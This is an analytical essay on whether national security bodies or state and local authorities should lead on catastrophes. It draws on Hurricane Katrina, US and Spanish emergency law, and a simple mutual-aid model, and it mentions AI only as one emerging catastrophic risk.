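# Who should lead on catastrophic risk: national security bodies or state, regional and local authorities, with the case of AI

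## Who answers for disasters and catastrophes

Emergency management is the work of preventing large-scale harm from accidents, attacks and natural hazards, and limiting that harm when prevention fails. Most countries share this work among several levels of government. A city's fire, police and medical services act first, a state or region supports them, and the national government adds money, equipment and people when the lower levels run short of them.

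The arrangement depends on local services still functioning once the emergency has begun. Hurricane Andrew disabled many such services in southern Florida in August 1992. According to *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay by the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli for the Social Science Research Council, the storm wrecked buildings that housed police, fire, welfare and medical services, and destroyed or badly damaged more than half the homes in the south of Dade County. Many social workers could not reach the people they looked after. In such a place outsiders have to take over part of the work. Should they come from the state government, a civilian agency in Washington, or the armed forces?

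A common argument, the capacity argument, is that the bodies governments built for defence and state security should lead on catastrophes that need more than local and regional authorities can supply, because they have the most people, equipment and intelligence of any national bodies. The argument has obvious appeal for dangers that no county has ever handled. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now on official lists of such dangers. RAND (2024), a research organisation working for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), assessed AI as one of six global threats, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

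Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what its users mean by "catastrophe", by "lead" and by "national security body".

### Disasters and catastrophes

Some disaster researchers think catastrophes differ in kind from disasters, though in ordinary speech a catastrophe is a very big disaster. Quarantelli (2000), in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, argued that this difference in kind should change how officials plan, and his later SSRC essay lists six ways the two differ.

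A catastrophe damages most of what a community has built, usually including the bases of its emergency services. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or heavily damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so people could not move in with relatives nearby, as disaster victims typically do. By contrast, the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, a major disaster, destroyed less than two per cent of the city's housing. Local officials cannot do their usual jobs in a catastrophe because they are dead, injured, cut off or without a place to work. Neighbouring towns cannot help because they have been hit too, and they may compete for the same supplies. Nearly all everyday activity stops at once. In a disaster much of it continues; 12,000 people went to the races in Los Angeles on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake. National media displace the local press in a catastrophe,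 and they check less and spread more rumours. National leaders also become directly involved, whereas a symbolic visit is normally enough.

The points about officials and neighbours matter most for deciding who leads. Money and lorries can come from almost anywhere, but if the city's own staff cannot work and the next county has nobody to lend, the usual first two sources of help are gone. Quarantelli accepted that outsiders may then have to fill many leadership roles, and he expected this to cause friction with the locals. But he thought command-and-control models worked badly in disasters and worse in catastrophes, and that planning from the ground up mattered even more in catastrophes. His criteria therefore support the first step of the capacity argument, but his views on command count against its conclusion.

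A catastrophe is an event that disables or overwhelms most of the responders and institutions in the area it strikes, and often in neighbouring areas too. A disaster is a serious event that local and regional institutions survive and can manage with outside help. Defined this way, catastrophes almost necessarily exceed local capacity, so the questions left to investigate are how often real events qualify and which local services fail.

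The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, defines a "catastrophic incident" by its harm, as a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to the people, economy or government of an area. The definition adds that such an incident "may include" one that "may rapidly exceed resources" of state and local government, or one that interrupts government so badly that national security could be threatened. Because of the words "may include", an event can count as catastrophic even if the state can cope with it. An older federal plan, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008), was stricter and reserved the term for incidents that almost immediately exceed the resources normally available to state and local authorities. The word "catastrophic" in an American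 document therefore does not always mean that state and local authorities are overwhelmed.

The 2022 Act also defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Hurricane Andrew, a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense, was far too small to meet either definition.

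### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA two jobs. The first was to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, with estimates covering the next 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. Congress named the officials they must work with, including the president's national security adviser, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), as well as the heads of NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Geological Survey. The U.S. Code requires a first report by 23 December 2023 and a new one every ten years.

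DHS published the resulting RAND assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months late by the release date given in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade, though it expects the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroid and comet strikes to stay constant.

For the second job, the U.S. Code requires DHS and FEMA to add a catastrophe annex to each federal interagency operational plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs: food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. Planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure are down, that the emergency is more than state and local governments can handle, and that those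 governments are damaged or "largely inoperable". They must also assume that the US military is fighting a war or is otherwise unable to give significant help at home.

That last assumption fits poorly with the capacity argument, because Congress asked for a strategy that does not rely on the armed forces even when the states have collapsed. This is limited evidence, since planning assumptions are meant to produce a plan that works even if things go badly, and Congress was not deciding whether the military would lead well. Still, the same Act gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, and it leaves FEMA's "civilian emergency management authority" unchanged.

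There is no clear public sign that the annex exists. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), which came out three months after the Act, lists five incident annexes, covering food and agriculture, biological, power outage, nuclear or radiological, and oil or chemical incidents. None deals with catastrophes in general. The Act makes delay easy because it sets no deadline for the annex itself. FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts to run until the annex is written. A National Level Exercise began in April 2026, but it is part of a series that FEMA runs under a 2006 law. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that the federal government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

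### Four phases and three senses of leading

The phases of an emergency call for different skills. Prevention makes the event less likely or stops it altogether, for example through a safety rule for a chemical plant or an arrest. Detection means noticing that an event has begun, which is easy for a hurricane but can take weeks for a new disease or a computer intrusion. Response saves lives and limits damage during the event, and recovery restores services, homes and livelihoods afterwards. Much of response and all of recovery is consequence management, which means dealing with the effects of an event, whatever its cause. Stopping the cause is a separate task and is often someone else's responsibility.

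Governments divide the phases in different ways. *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes five American "mission areas": prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. According to the OECD, the job of reducing a risk before an incident usually falls to whichever federal agency knows the subject, and these agencies' powers vary widely, but management is more centralised once an incident has started.

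A body leads when it holds final authority over a stated task. The body that supplies the most people, money or equipment may not lead anything. Authority takes three forms: setting rules in advance that others must follow, coordinating organisations that each keep their own chain of command, and commanding, which means giving orders that others must obey.

FEMA's 2023 plan distinguishes coordination from command. Under "incident command", a single commander sets the objectives and has overall responsibility. Under "unified command", several bodies with a claim to authority over the incident direct it jointly, with one set of objectives and one plan. "Unified coordination" is a looser arrangement between federal and state governments, in which nobody can direct another organisation's actions. Coordination can be a bigger job than command. At a large plant fire in Canada that never spread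 beyond a single community, the researcher Joseph Scanlon counted 348 organisations on site. They included 69 government bodies from four levels of government, not counting the 31 fire departments.

Suppose a bomb explodes in a crowded American railway station. Before the attack, the Attorney General was responsible for coordinating law enforcement bodies to detect and prevent it. At the station, a local incident commander directs the rescue, or a unified command does if several services share authority. The FBI leads the criminal investigation and intelligence work, and everyone treats the explosion as terrorism until the Attorney General decides otherwise. If the president declares an emergency or a major disaster, FEMA coordinates federal help. The Department of Defense can send troops, aircraft and doctors, which stay under military command while supporting the civilian response. During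 the recovery, which may last years, state and local governments say what they want rebuilt and federal agencies help them rebuild it.

Security and civilian bodies both lead in this case, but in different phases and senses. The military has more people and equipment than any of the others but leads none of the tasks. The boundaries between security and civilian roles can be fine. The Attorney General may appoint a senior federal law enforcement official to represent the investigation in the group that coordinates the response. According to FEMA's plan, that official still needs the group's approval to use the police and security support assigned to the disaster. A claim that security bodies should lead on catastrophes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the phase and the sense of leading.

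### The locality first, with help on request

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. In an emergency, this means that the locality acts first and each higher level comes in when the one below asks. Under the same principle, a level that cannot do the task adequately has no claim to keep it.

American emergency managers describe their system as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", a saying repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). A governor who expects to run short can borrow responders and equipment from other states under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. Such lending between neighbouring authorities is called mutual aid, and governors need not exhaust it before asking for federal help. The president can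 then declare an emergency or a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and FEMA coordinates the federal agencies. In 2023 FEMA assisted with 84 declared emergencies and disasters. For catastrophes, the 2008 annex made an exception that let federal agencies move resources before anyone asked. Where state and local authorities could not establish or maintain a working command structure, the federal government could set one up until they recovered. Even then, resources waited at a staging area near the incident until state or local commanders called on them.

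*Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021) describes Spain's three levels of civil protection, drawing on interviews with officials at each. Every municipality of more than 20,000 people must have its own civil protection team and emergency plans. Each autonomous region has a coordinating body above the municipalities. At the national level, a civil protection directorate in the Interior Ministry sets the structure and minimum content of all these plans, so the national government makes rules even for emergencies it does not command. National help usually starts with a request. For example, a regional official who wants the Military Emergencies Unit (UME) asks the national government's delegate in the region. The delegate passes the request to the civil protection directorate, which passes it to the Defence Ministry, which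 activates the unit. This chain is long for an emergency, so in practice the region often telephones the unit early to let it get ready. The national government can also take charge itself when an emergency is of national interest.

In Australia the states and territories are responsible for preparedness, response, relief and recovery within their borders, and under the Australian Government's crisis management framework the national government does not aim to replicate what they can do. It helps when a state asks. It may also help without a request if it judges that a crisis has exceeded or will exceed what the state can handle, after consulting the state where practicable. If a crisis affects several states, or touches a national responsibility such as foreign relations, the two levels manage it jointly. Exceeded capacity, the main condition in the capacity argument, therefore leads to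 national support in the Australian framework, while shared management follows when a crisis spreads across borders. The American annex of 2008 used a different test for a federal command structure, which was whether local authorities could still direct a response at all. This differs from exceeded capacity because a government can run out of ambulances and still be able to give orders, or the reverse.

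These systems also depend on legal categories, which new kinds of events do not always fit. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump, and in 1980 he did the same for the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift. He relied on the broad term "other catastrophe" in the disaster law of the time. The declarations caused much argument over whether the law covered anything beyond natural events. Today, when an incident gets no Stafford Act declaration, presidential directives and existing powers determine which federal agency leads, and FEMA may assist another department.

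American policy is moving responsibility for disasters from the federal government to states and localities. President Donald Trump's FEMA Review Council reported in May 2026 with proposals that, according to CBS News, would give states far more responsibility for preparedness, response and recovery. Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) reports that in October FEMA's head told state officials to build up reserves and capabilities so that they could handle most disasters without federal help. "Most disasters" leaves room for a federal lead in the worst cases. But NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary from an association of special-purpose local governments, lists standards for catastrophic planning and exercises among the ways to equip states and localities to lead, which is close to the reverse of the capacity argument.

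### Which bodies count as security bodies

A national security body is a national organisation whose main task is defence, intelligence or state security, such as the armed forces, a signals intelligence agency or a national security council. A civilian national body is a national regulator, standards institute, health agency or emergency agency outside defence and intelligence. A sub-national authority is a state, provincial, regional, county or city government, including its emergency services and regulators.

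Several organisations are hard to classify. The FBI is a police force, but it acts as a security body when it collects intelligence and leads on terrorism. The state National Guards are military, yet the 2022 Act lists them among the non-federal partners. Spain's UME belongs to the Defence Ministry and its members are soldiers, but it exists to respond to fires, floods, snowstorms and earthquakes, and a civilian authority normally directs its deployments. It makes up about one per cent of the personnel Spain can mobilise for civil protection. Sevilla Molina and colleagues describe the unit as military capacity under civilian direction, a combination that the capacity argument tends to leave out.

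FEMA is the hardest agency to classify. Carter established it in 1979 as an independent agency responsible for both emergency management and civil defence, after state governors had asked for a single federal office to work with. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved it into the new DHS and narrowed its mission. In 2006, following Katrina, Congress reversed many of those changes but kept FEMA in DHS. A bill to make it independent again and remove "acts of terrorism" from its stated mission passed a House committee by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025 but has not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) sets out the dispute. Supporters of independence argue that FEMA's present position confuses disaster response with national security and strains relations between the heads of FEMA and DHS, which harms operations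 and funding. Opponents reply that a reorganisation would use significant resources and might not fix the most pressing problems.

FEMA's main task makes it a civilian national body, and the 2022 Act describes its authority in those words. But under the 2023 plan, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the federal response "through the FEMA Administrator", so the civilian emergency managers answer to the head of a department created to protect the United States against terrorism.

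## Do catastrophes exceed local and regional capacity?

Written out in full, the capacity argument has four premises:

1. Catastrophes need more people, equipment, money and expertise than sub-national authorities can supply.
2. Whoever can supply what a catastrophe needs should lead on it.
3. At the national level, the body that can supply it is a national security body.
4. AI could cause catastrophes of this kind.

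If premises 1 to 3 are true, national security bodies should lead on catastrophes, and premise 4 extends that conclusion to AI. The argument works only if its key words keep the same meaning throughout. Premise 2 switches from "supply" to "lead", although a body can do either without the other. "Sub-national authorities" in premise 1 could mean all those in the country or only those in the stricken area, and the premise is much easier to defend if it means only those in the stricken area.

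### Who holds which premise

Most of the American writing on these premises followed Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. Premise 1 has the widest support. A Senate committee made it true by definition in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), describing a catastrophe as something that "almost immediately exceeds state and local resources". James Carafano, a defence analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument to Congress less than three weeks after the storm. He said in *Improving the National Response to Catastrophic Disaster* (2005) that states and cities may run out of resources at the outset of a catastrophe, so national help has to arrive within hours.

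Far fewer people accept premise 2, that the supplier should lead. The White House's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006) comes closest. Its closing chapter, *Transforming National Preparedness*, called on the federal government to be ready to take over incident command if a catastrophe overwhelmed or incapacitated state and local command structures, until those authorities were working again. This is narrower than premise 2, because a shortage of supplies alone would not trigger a takeover.

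Carafano rejected premise 2 even for catastrophes. He thought state and local leaders should stay in charge and that a federal takeover might make the response more confused. Hayes (2015), in *DOD Response Under the Stafford Act*, an article in a US military journal, took the same view of any state or local government still able to act. Weitz (2006), in *Federalism and Domestic Disasters*, accepted that the federal government needed more capability but wanted its programmes to "supplement, not supplant" everyone else's efforts.

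Defenders of Premise 3 mainly treat it as a claim about who has the resources. Hayes called the depth of the defence establishment "unmatched" by anything states and cities can hold in reserve. Carafano wanted the military, mostly the National Guard, to provide the large forces that only a catastrophe requires. The White House took the national security system, with its single chain of command from the president to the field, as a model for homeland security. But it wanted the Secretary of Homeland Security to lead the federal response, and the military to lead only in extraordinary circumstances. Frances Fragos Townsend, who led the review, told reporters that the military might be "the last and only resort", according to The Washington Times (2006), but she described a supporting role for it. The Senate committee proposed a stronger emergency authority inside DHS.

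Premise 4 is the newest. The OECD observes that newer risks give less warning, and that the federal government might therefore have to do more about them. It gives AI as an example of an emerging risk that American agencies are studying. However, a larger federal role need not mean a federal lead, and the agencies studying these risks belong to DHS, not to the armed forces or the intelligence services.

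None of these writers holds all four premises. The full argument combines claims that different people made for different purposes, and two of the firmest advocates of using military resources, Carafano and Hayes, reject the inference that whoever supplies the resources should lead. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means premise 2 needs its own defence, however strong the evidence for premise 1 is.

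### What Katrina did to local and state government

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and affected an area about the size of Great Britain. The Senate committee put the death toll at 1,577 by May 2006. The storm destroyed 300,000 homes or made them unlivable, ten times as many as Hurricane Andrew, and caused economic losses of $125 billion to $150 billion. Levees and floodwalls failed in New Orleans, and water covered about 80 per cent of the city.

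Many local services lost the means to do their work during Hurricane Katrina. The White House reported that the storm severely damaged 95 per cent of homes and businesses in Waveland, Mississippi. It also destroyed the supplies that town officials had stored ten miles north for safety. The fire department of Grand Isle, Louisiana, lost everything, and Slidell had to close more than half its fire stations. In New Orleans the police lost their headquarters and hundreds of vehicles, and about 147 officers abandoned their posts, though most of the force carried on.

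Command broke down as well. Flooding closed the emergency operations centre in New Orleans on 30 August. The mayor worked from a Hyatt hotel and had no reliable way to contact anyone outside it for nearly 48 hours. Louisiana's main radio system for mutual aid failed, and repairs took days. One state senator described people dropping messages in bottles from helicopters. Neighbouring cities and counties, which would usually have sent help, had been hit too and had none to spare.

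By the definition used here, Katrina was a catastrophe for much of the coast, and premise 1 holds for the towns and cities it struck. It is less clear whether the premise holds for the state governments. In its review, the White House concluded that the storm had destroyed local government and incapacitated the state, so federal officials had to take on incident command. "Incapacitated" seems too strong for Louisiana. The same review records that by the morning of 31 August Governor Kathleen Blanco had arranged for Texas to shelter thousands of people from the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium where many had taken refuge. She also commandeered private school buses to move people stranded on a raised motorway junction. The reviewers did not set out to assess state and local responses, which is another reason to be careful with their verdict on the state.

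Before the storm, Louisiana carried out what the Senate committee called the largest evacuation of a threatened population ever. It worked for people with cars, but New Orleans did not provide the transport it had promised to people without them, and the governor's request for federal help did not mention buses. More than 100,000 residents were still in the city when the storm arrived. Afterwards, as many as 200 city buses parked in safe places went unused because city officials communicated poorly with each other.

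### Who came to help

Federal, state and local agencies rescued about 60,000 people. The US Coast Guard rescued 33,000 of them, more than half, and FEMA's urban search and rescue teams rescued more than 6,500. The Senate committee credited another 21,000, about a third of the total, to the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries and the out-of-state agencies that came to help it.

The Coast Guard is the best evidence for giving national bodies a large role. It is an armed service, but it belongs to DHS and rescues people every day. It has legal authority to rescue people from floods wherever its crews can usefully go. Before Katrina, it moved its vessels and aircraft out of the storm's path but kept them close enough to return quickly. Its front-line officers could make decisions on the spot. These practices probably explain its success better than its place in the national government,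 because other federal bodies did much worse.

Most of the soldiers deployed after Hurricane Katrina came from the states. More than 50,000 National Guard members eventually deployed from 54 states, territories and the District of Columbia, and those in Louisiana and Mississippi served under the governors. The disaster area had about 3,000 regular federal troops by 1 September and 14,232 by 5 September. Large active-duty ground units began to deploy only about five days after landfall, according to *Hurricane Katrina: Better Plans and Exercises Needed* (2006), a Government Accountability Office audit.

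These figures complicate premise 1. The authorities in the stricken area could not supply what it needed, but the American states together supplied more troops than the federal government did. However, the Senate committee found that neither Louisiana, Mississippi nor the interstate mutual aid compact could manage a deployment of troops from across the country. The National Guard Bureau, a federal office, had to solicit the troops, and it had no plan for doing so.

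Some help did have to come from Washington. The federal Department of Transportation assembled more than 1,100 buses. Federal departments and private airlines flew over 24,000 people out of New Orleans, the largest civilian airlift ever on American soil. A group of states probably could not have improvised that in a week.

### What the federal government could not do

Federal officials were slow to learn what had happened. The National Weather Service received a report of a levee breach at 9.12 on the morning of landfall. At six that evening the DHS operations centre was still telling senior officials that, according to preliminary reports, the levees had held. At about the same time, FEMA press officer Marty Bahamonde saw the flooding from a Coast Guard helicopter and was struck by how accurate the earlier local reports had been. A summary of what he had seen reached the White House just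 after midnight.

Federal leaders were slow too. The Senate committee found that Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, took 36 hours after landfall to appoint an official to oversee the federal response. He never activated the Catastrophic Incident Annex of the time, which would have let agencies act before the states asked. The committee concluded that FEMA "has never been prepared" for an event on this scale. For over a year, the agency had operated with more than 15 per cent of its posts vacant. Its director, Michael Brown, had little or no relevant experience before he joined it.

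FEMA had placed more supplies in the region than ever before, but they ran out. In the first two weeks, the federal government sent more resources to Louisiana than it had sent to Florida for all of the previous year's hurricanes combined. For roughly the first ten days, it could not provide the meals, water and ice that Mississippi requested. Florida's state government set up a supply line that helped fill this gap and was crucial in southern Mississippi.

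Other help existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The White House gave a long list:

- The Department of the Interior offered 300 boats, 11 aircraft and 300 dump trucks and other vehicles, but the federal plan had no effective way of putting them to use.
- The American Bus Association spent a whole day trying to find someone at FEMA with whom to coordinate buses.
- A private company had 600,000 tarpaulins available during an acute shortage of covers for damaged roofs.
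- A German firm offered a satellite and mobile telephone system that could handle 5,000 calls at once, then waited five days for a written order from US Northern Command, the military command responsible for North America.

The last case shows that a security body can cause delays like any other bureaucracy. The Defense Department normally put FEMA's requests through a 21-step process, which its acting deputy secretary suspended on 30 August. The department then seems to have responded quickly, and in the second week its logistics specialists helped improve FEMA's supply system. But active-duty and National Guard forces worked under separate commands. Bush asked the three governors involved, including his brother Jeb in Florida, to put all the troops under one general. Hayes recounts that all three refused. The Senate committee praised the troops for saving lives and restoring order but found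 that the department was "not organized, funded, or structured" to act as a first responder in every domestic catastrophe.

National bodies had also failed years earlier, at the prevention stage. Local levee districts did not have the engineers or equipment to check whether the flood defences gave the intended protection. This is another example of premise 1, with expertise as the scarce resource. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which designed and built the system, had that expertise. According to the committee, the Corps had for several years told state and local officials that the system could withstand a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane, without an adequate study to support the claim. Forensic teams later found that floodwalls on two canals had failed under forces they were supposedly built to withstand.

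The committee's staff interviewed more than 325 witnesses and reviewed over 838,000 pages of documents, but concentrated on New Orleans and the first week or so. They gathered less evidence on military decisions because the White House and the Defense Department restricted interviews with senior officials. The committee could not establish why Bush waited until 3 September to order in the active-duty ground troops.

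On this evidence, premise 1 is true of the areas Katrina hit. But a local shortage does not mean that a national body has the missing resources ready to use. In the first week, the federal government had many of those resources elsewhere in the country but could not get them to the coast.

### When every neighbour needs help at once

Katrina disabled nearby towns and counties, but most of the country could still lend help. To see what happens as an event spreads, suppose a country has ten regions, each with 100 units of emergency capacity, counting crews, vehicles, hospital beds and so on as if they were interchangeable. Each region can lend the others 30 units and must keep 70 for its own everyday emergencies. Any region struck by a catastrophe needs 300 units.

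If one region is hit, it has its own 100 units and can borrow 30 from each of the other nine, which makes 370. It needs 300, so it has 70 to spare. If four regions are hit, they need 1,200 between them. They have 400 of their own and can borrow 180 from the other six, so they are 620 short.

| Regions hit | Need | Own capacity | Loans | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 270 | none |
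| 2 | 600 | 200 | 240 | 160 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 400 | 180 | 620 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Each additional region hit adds 230 units to the shortfall, because it needs 200 units more than it has and can no longer lend its 30. For *k* regions the shortfall is 230*k* − 300, so with these numbers mutual aid fails once a second region is hit. Different numbers would change that threshold, but as long as a stricken region needs more than it has, mutual aid must fail by the time the event reaches every region, because no region is left to lend.

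The example is optimistic because the stricken regions keep all their own capacity, which Waveland did not. If a catastrophe destroys all of a single region's capacity, its unharmed neighbours can lend it 270 units against a need of 300, leaving it 30 short. Borrowed crews also take time to arrive. Louisiana got valuable teams and equipment through the interstate compact, but paperwork and confusion about approvals delayed them.

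American planners have often underestimated how far a catastrophe can spread. A federal planning scenario in use at the time of Katrina described a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, hitting a large city. The White House pointed out that the scenario projected fewer deaths and less damage than Katrina caused as a Category 3, because the planners had counted only the harm to one metropolitan area. Another scenario involved terrorists setting off a single nuclear device, although al-Qaida was known for attacking several places at once. In 2011, a national exercise simulated a magnitude 7.7 earthquake along the New Madrid Fault in the Midwest, affecting several states. Hayes reports that such an earthquake would probably require more military support than any previous disaster. The COVID-19 pandemic hit every state within weeks, and a failure in an AI system that many regions rely on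 could in principle do so within hours.

Simultaneous shocks therefore provide the strongest support for premise 1, on both the wider and the narrower reading. When all ten regions are hit, the country's sub-national authorities are 2,000 units short in total, and moving units between them does not reduce that shortfall. The country needs a reserve that the regions do not hold, or help from abroad.

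This leaves open who should be in command. The 620 units missing in the four-region case could come from the army, from a civilian agency's warehouses or from contractors paid out of a national fund. In each case, they could work under the direction of the stricken regions, as the National Guard did in Louisiana. The example does support having a national body divide up the loans, since four regions would be competing for the same 180 units. Hayes noted in 2015 that the states had never had to settle competing claims of this kind under their compact. The national body could coordinate the loans without directing the rescue.

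A national power to compel lending could cut the shortfall from 620 to 200, but only if the six unharmed regions each handed over all 100 of their units, which would leave them with no emergency services. In the ten-region case, the same power would not reduce the shortfall.

### Is the shortage a choice?

One objection to premise 1 is that local authorities lack capacity partly because they and their funders have chosen not to pay for it. On this view, the remedy would be to fund local services better, and moving authority to the national level might even make matters worse by giving cities another reason not to prepare.

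New Orleans lies largely below sea level, and Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of it in 1965. Yet the city repeatedly turned down requests from its fire and police departments for money to buy boats. The Senate committee found that when Hurricane Katrina arrived, the fire department had no boats and the police had five. The Louisiana National Guard kept many of its boats at a barracks on some of the lowest ground in the city, and the barracks flooded. The state underfunded its emergency management office. The Orleans Levee District, which had its own taxing powers, devoted attention and resources to casinos, restaurants, a karate club and a beautician school.

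Federal, state and local officials had foreseen the danger. In a 2004 exercise about an imaginary "Hurricane Pam", they concluded that flooding in New Orleans could threaten 60,000 lives and disable local resources for weeks or months. The resulting plans were still drafts when Katrina struck.

The usual reply is that no city can sensibly buy enough for an event it may see once in a century. Carafano thought it would be "ruinously expensive" for local governments, or for civilian federal agencies, to keep the spare capacity that a catastrophe demands. Hayes likewise considered it well known that states and cities cannot afford large reserves, which is why they rely on one another. A catastrophe might also destroy a local stockpile, as happened in Waveland.

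To meet a need of 300 units on its own, each of the ten regions would have to buy another 200, or 2,000 across the country. Almost all of them would stand idle almost all of the time. If catastrophes only ever strike one region at a time, a single shared reserve of 200 units protects every region for a tenth of the cost, even without loans between neighbours. This is a good reason for a national reserve, which pools risk as insurance does.

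But the saving disappears if all ten regions need the reserve at once, because the national reserve would then have to hold 2,000 units, as many as ten separate local reserves combined. So the reply works best for large catastrophes in one place and worst for simultaneous ones, where premise 1 is strongest.

This difficulty does not affect Carafano's further point that the armed forces can use the same medical, security and engineering units in wars and occupations, so the country benefits from its spending on them between catastrophes. But those units may be abroad when a catastrophe comes. Carafano recognized this and wanted states to have volunteer forces ready for when the National Guard was away.

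The reply is also stronger for some kinds of capacity than for others. It applies well to thousands of troops, hospital beds for a whole region or food for a quarter of a million people in shelters, but hardly to a few boats in a city below sea level, or to parking buses on high ground and having drivers for them. Weitz described the common planning assumption that communities must manage largely by themselves for up to 72 hours, and Hayes says rescuers are most likely to save lives in those same 72 hours. If both are right, modest local spending may matter more to survival than a much larger reserve that arrives on the fourth day.

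Several proposals would raise local capacity without asking every county to prepare alone. *Homeland Security Is Hometown Security* (Liquorie, 2015), a thesis by a Maryland police captain, found that federal doctrine had no comprehensive plan for integrating local, state and federal responses. Liquorie recommended a better interstate compact, a county-based system for building national capacity, changes to federal grants and joint planning teams. He cited existing models, including a catastrophic earthquake plan for Southern California and a joint plan by Chicago, its county, the state of Illinois and FEMA to prepare for a nuclear device.

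The ability to give orders may be the cheapest capacity to protect. When Carafano testified, not every city had a spare or mobile command post, and he singled out the survival of state and local government as a concern because his case for leaving them in charge depended on it. An operations centre above the flood line and radios that kept working would have let New Orleans direct the helicopters sent to it, although they would not have increased the number available.

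## Does exceeded capacity justify national command?

According to premise 2, whoever can supply what a catastrophe needs should lead on it. But in an emergency, one body can easily supply resources while another directs their use. For example, a fire crew from another region can work under a local fire chief while its home region pays its wages and keeps the right to call it back. The step from supplying to leading seems natural because the two often go together elsewhere, as with construction, where whoever pays for a building usually decides what gets built.

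Spain is a good place to test whether exceeded capacity justifies national command, because Spanish law lets either the region or the national government direct the same emergency with much the same resources. Four days after floods struck eastern Spain in October 2024, A. Salvador Sancho argued in the newspaper *El Mundo* that if an emergency needs enormous resources that only the national government has, that government must always manage it and cannot give up that duty. The constitutional lawyer Quadra-Salcedo Janini (2025) replies in *La dirección y la coordinación de las emergencias de protección civil* that Spain's 2015 civil protection law lets a region direct an emergency even when it needs national resources. National police or soldiers who help in such an emergency stay under their own officers, but those officers take direction from the authority named in the region's plan. The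 Military Emergencies Unit routinely works this way.

This reply settles what Spanish law allows. Whether the law is wise depends on what a country gains or loses when the national government takes command as well as sending supplies.

### Reasons to move command upwards

Conflicting orders waste time, so an emergency needs one person who can settle disputes. Under Spanish rules, every service that takes part, from whatever level of government, works under the person directing the emergency plan. A regional councillor can be that person just as well as a national minister can, so the need for a single decision-maker only starts to favour the national level when an emergency crosses a regional border. Each region then has its own director, and nobody directs the whole response.

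Allocation is a better reason for national command. In the earlier example of ten regions, four stricken regions competed for the 180 units that the other six could lend. Suppose a national body gives each stricken region 45 units. Six hours later a dam fails in one of those regions, which now needs 60 more. The national body can take 20 from each of the other three, but those units are already at work and their hosts will want to keep them. Allocation therefore has to include the power to recall units. That power gives the national body some command over the response, because a region that may lose nearly half its borrowed units at any moment does not fully control its own rescue.

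In Spain, once the Interior Minister declares an emergency to be of national interest, the minister can require help from regions that the emergency has not touched. Without a declaration, those regions choose whether to help. Quadra-Salcedo Janini thinks this power is what justifies a declaration when several regions are in trouble, since the state can send its own resources without one. But the power to send crews from one region to another is much narrower than the power to decide where they search once they arrive.

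The remaining reason for national command is delay. An authority hit by a disaster may not know what it needs, or may ask for the wrong things, as Louisiana did when its request before Katrina left out buses. A national commander would not have to wait for a request. But the national government can also avoid the wait by sending help unasked and letting local commanders use it, roughly as the American catastrophe annex of 2008 provided. The risk of delay is therefore a reason to send help early, and a reason to transfer command only if nobody in the area can use that help.

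The original premise therefore needs narrowing. Command should move up when lower authorities can no longer direct a response, and some of it should move up when several of them need the same scarce resources.

### What a national commander lacks

Much of the knowledge a rescue depends on is local, such as which underpass floods first, which care home has no generator, and who owns a digger. A commander in the capital learns these things from reports, which may be late or wrong, as reports about the levees were during Katrina.

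But national bodies can detect a storm before it arrives and compare problems across regions. During the 2024 flood, the national weather agency and the Júcar river authority, also a national body, sent reports to the Valencian officials in charge. So the argument from knowledge favours different levels for different decisions. Local officials are better placed to choose between two streets, while a national forecaster may be better placed to judge whether a whole province needs a warning.

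A second objection is that many of those who help in a disaster are not under any government's command. They are neighbours, volunteers, charities and firms, who organise themselves as they go. At the Canadian plant fire described earlier, most of the organisations on site were neither government bodies nor fire departments. An official can ask such groups for help, tell them where it is needed or keep them out of danger, but has little power to give them orders. Emergency plans modelled on a military chain of command, which Quarantelli distrusted, therefore leave out much of the response. The usual reply, that soldiers, police and fire crews still need orders, is true but justifies command only over those services.

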